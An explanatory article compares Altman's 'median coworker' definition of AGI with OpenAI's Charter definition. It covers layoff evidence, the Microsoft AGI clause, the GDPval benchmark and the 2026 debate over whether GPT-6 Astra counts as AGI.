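Company announcements and survey answers differ on what AI has done to jobs so far. Claims Journal reports that HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and Commonwealth Bank of Australia have all announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs. Neowin reports that the job-search sites Indeed and Glassdoor cut 1,300 employees after their own AI became good at matching candidates to jobs. If Altman is right that companies blame AI for layoffs whether or not it is the reason, such announcements are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts.

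The economist Servaas Storm, a harsh critic of the AI industry, cites a 2026 survey of 6,000 firms in four countries, in which about 80% reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. The survey is compatible with the announcements, since a few large employers can cut thousands of jobs while most firms report no effect.

Layoff announcements would also miss part of any effect. An employer may find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to fire someone, and then young people looking for the entry-level jobs that Altman was relieved about would lose out first. These figures also reflect tools that mostly fell well short of a median coworker, so they can't establish what AGI would do.

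## How it differs from the definition in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Altman's median coworker has never been the company's official definition. OpenAI published the Charter definition in April 2018, four years before the Greylock interview. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) quotes the same definition as current in late October 2026.

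OpenAI's leaders haven't always repeated the Charter's definition exactly. In *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". A payroll program is automated, but someone still has to run it, so the shorter wording drops the requirement of autonomy. They probably didn't mean to drop it, since they went on to describe a system that needs "minimal human input".

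| | Coworker definition | Charter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Match | Outperform |
| Compared with | One median human | "Humans", at no stated level |
| Work covered | Anything a remote coworker does at a computer | "Most economically valuable work", physical work included |
| Learning | Must be able to learn a new job | Not mentioned |
| Autonomy | As much as an ordinary employee has | "Highly autonomous" |

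The Charter's definition is stricter about quality and autonomy. A new employee can ask a manager ten questions a day and still be worth hiring, but nobody would call a system highly autonomous if it asked that many. Altman's definition is stricter about learning. It is also stricter about breadth, at least for computer work, because he wanted a system that could do any remote job, while the Charter requires one that can do only "most" work.

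"Most" is ambiguous because OpenAI doesn't say whether to count jobs, hours or wages. Suppose employers pay $60 billion a year for office work and $40 billion for nursing and building. A system that outperforms people at all the office work covers 60% of paid work by value, so it counts as AGI. Competition then cuts the price of office work by nine-tenths, to $6 billion. The same system now covers only $6 billion of $46 billion, or 13%, so it no longer counts as AGI. Using prices from before the system arrived would fix this, but the definition would have to specify that.

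### Two systems that would split the definitions

A system that could learn any remote job and do it exactly as well as the median employee would meet Altman's definition but not the Charter's, because it would be no better than people at any job. Among 101 bookkeepers, for example, it would outperform 50, tie with one and do worse than the other 50.

One could object that this system would also be far faster and cheaper than a bookkeeper, and a client might well call that outperforming. If speed and price count, the system meets both definitions. The difference between "match" and "outperform" then nearly disappears, since software that does a job as well as a person will usually do it faster. The Charter's wording leaves open whether speed and price count.

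A system could meet the Charter definition but fail Altman's if its makers had fixed its skills. For example, it might work unsupervised, with robots where it needs them, and outperform the best people in 600 of 1,000 occupations, with those 600 accounting for 70% of all wages. That would meet the Charter definition. But the system would fail Altman's because it couldn't learn the 601st job, which a median person could learn with some training.

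Many people would hesitate to call this second machine general, which is a point in Altman's favor. It might not meet the Charter definition for long either. If most people now work in occupations newer than 1940, as Brynjolfsson's figure implies, a machine with only the skills of that year could not do most of today's work. A system therefore has to learn to remain AGI under the Charter, even though the Charter doesn't mention learning.

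### Does the Charter reduce people to labor too?

The complaints about the tone of Altman's definition don't apply to the Charter's. The Charter doesn't mention a median human or rank people, and Jon Lam's charge of eugenics would have been harder to make against the phrase "economically valuable work".

The objection to measuring intelligence by economic output applies to both definitions, and Vallor originally aimed it at the Charter's. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a similar case in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She said the definition "privileges economic productivity" over care and ethical judgment, among other things, and asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. She also pointed out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation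 and what societies choose to reward. For example, looking after a child counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does.

The fear of replacement applies more strongly to the Charter's definition of AGI than to Altman's. An employer would have no reason except price to replace an employee with a system that is only as good. A system that met the Charter's definition would also do better work and need no supervision.

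Unlike Altman's remark, the Charter definition came with commitments. OpenAI says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and that it will use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI doesn't mention jobs in these commitments, but the one about power relates to Brynjolfsson's worry.

### What depended on the formal definition

Altman changed his informal definition from one interview to the next without consequences, whereas OpenAI had made promises that depended on the Charter's formal definition.

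In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI's reason was that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would vary, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

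The definition affects when OpenAI must keep its Charter promise to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, and start assisting it. The Charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", where success means building AGI. Suppose such a rival will probably have a median remote coworker within two years but needs ten to outperform people at most paid work. OpenAI would have to stop competing under Altman's definition but not under the Charter's. The promise would be hard to enforce under either definition, because the Charter doesn't appoint anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough or safe enough.

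The other commitment was to Microsoft, which OpenAI named as its preferred partner in 2019 when it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison recounts that for years afterward, their agreement included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This clause gave Microsoft good reason to want a more exact definition than the Charter's.

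In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, the agreement added this test to wording much like the Charter's, about outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work.

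Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since a company can build a very capable system and lose the income to a cheaper competitor. The measure makes more sense as protection for Microsoft, which would not lose its rights just because a new model impressed OpenAI's board. OpenAI was making a loss at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so the definition mattered less than before.

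In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement without mentioning AGI. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both took the phrase about progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger supports that reading.

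### GDPval

*GDPval* is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of the Charter definition. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within those sectors, they chose the mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, concierges and private detectives.

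Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Each task took an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's, spending over an hour on each comparison. They weren't told which was which, but they could sometimes guess because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

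The first results, in September 2025, covered 220 of the tasks. Experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that later model, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GDPval doesn't test either definition exactly. The 84.9% score counts ties with human professionals, so it measures whether AI matches people, which is Altman's standard, while the Charter requires AI to outperform them. The professionals are experienced, so they are well above Altman's median. Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, well under half of all American wages, so the score doesn't show that AI meets the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work".

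A bigger difficulty is that most jobs are more than a series of tasks, as OpenAI itself says in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). It gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right way to help. GDPval's tasks start after that decision, and the model gets the relevant files, full instructions and one attempt.

Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that help by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context, which an employee has to do most days.

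Their cost figures show how much human work remains around each task. Producing the work with GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than having an expert do it. But an expert still has to check the result, which costs $86 on average, and redo it if it isn't good enough, which costs $361. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, so the expected cost of trying it once was about $307 ($86 for checking, 61% of $361 for redoing, and less than a dollar for the model). That is only 1.18 times cheaper than using an expert from the start. With GPT-5.5's score and the same costs, the work would be about 2.6 times cheaper, but an expert would still have to check everything.

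Rare disasters also matter more in a job than in a single task. When experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated roughly 3% of it catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. That is about one in 55 of all the tasks. An employee who did one such task a day would make a catastrophic mistake about every eleven weeks, and few would keep the job for a year. Newer models probably do better, but a score based on wins and ties doesn't measure by how much.

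### The claims of 2026

In August 2026 Altman told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI. The prediction would be hard to prove wrong because it depends on what Altman calls AGI, and he has used several standards since 2022. Outsiders would also have trouble checking a system that OpenAI had not released. Information Age reports that at around the same time he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast.

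Brockman went further at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and suggested that people might later see this model as the moment AGI arrived. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Before the April agreement, OpenAI would have had to submit a formal declaration to the expert panel.

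Brockman's evidence fits Altman's definition better than the Charter's. He stressed that Astra can control a computer, fill out forms and "zip through spreadsheets", which is remote office work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% on a test of computer use, with about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI claimed an AGI era, but as EconoTimes noticed, the announcement gives no score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work.

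He also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 abstract environments that come without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules for itself. This is closer to the learning Altman's definition requires than anything in GDPval. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that let it reuse earlier reasoning. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But learning the rules of a puzzle falls far short of learning to be a doctor, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

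Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Brockman and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so his endorsement is weak evidence for the claim.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He may well be right, but neither definition requires all human cognitive abilities. An employer doesn't need a bookkeeper who can do everything an eight-year-old can. Johnson gave a more relevant answer, saying that nobody could establish that Astra was AGI without a stable definition to judge it by. OpenAI's other formula, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", doesn't help, because it doesn't specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, or at what.

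Researchers who had worked on AGI long before OpenAI existed were also unpersuaded. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach thought a truly intelligent system should learn much more from much less reading. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disagreed because he thinks AGI had already arrived with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. He considers generality separate from level of ability, and thinks both of OpenAI's definitions mix the two.

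By late October there was more direct evidence. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. That is impressive, since models had failed every task when a colleague earlier tried to automate his own job, but an employee who regularly left a third of the work undone would not keep the job.

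In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (November 2026) called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and admitted that this leaves out most actual jobs. When he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course, it did work that he thought would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game, and he had to point out both problems because the model hadn't detected them. This is a weakness in autonomy, which the Charter requires and any employer would also care about.

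Epoch repeated its tests that month on Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch's researchers are probably well above the median worker, so a system could fail this test and still meet Altman's definition.
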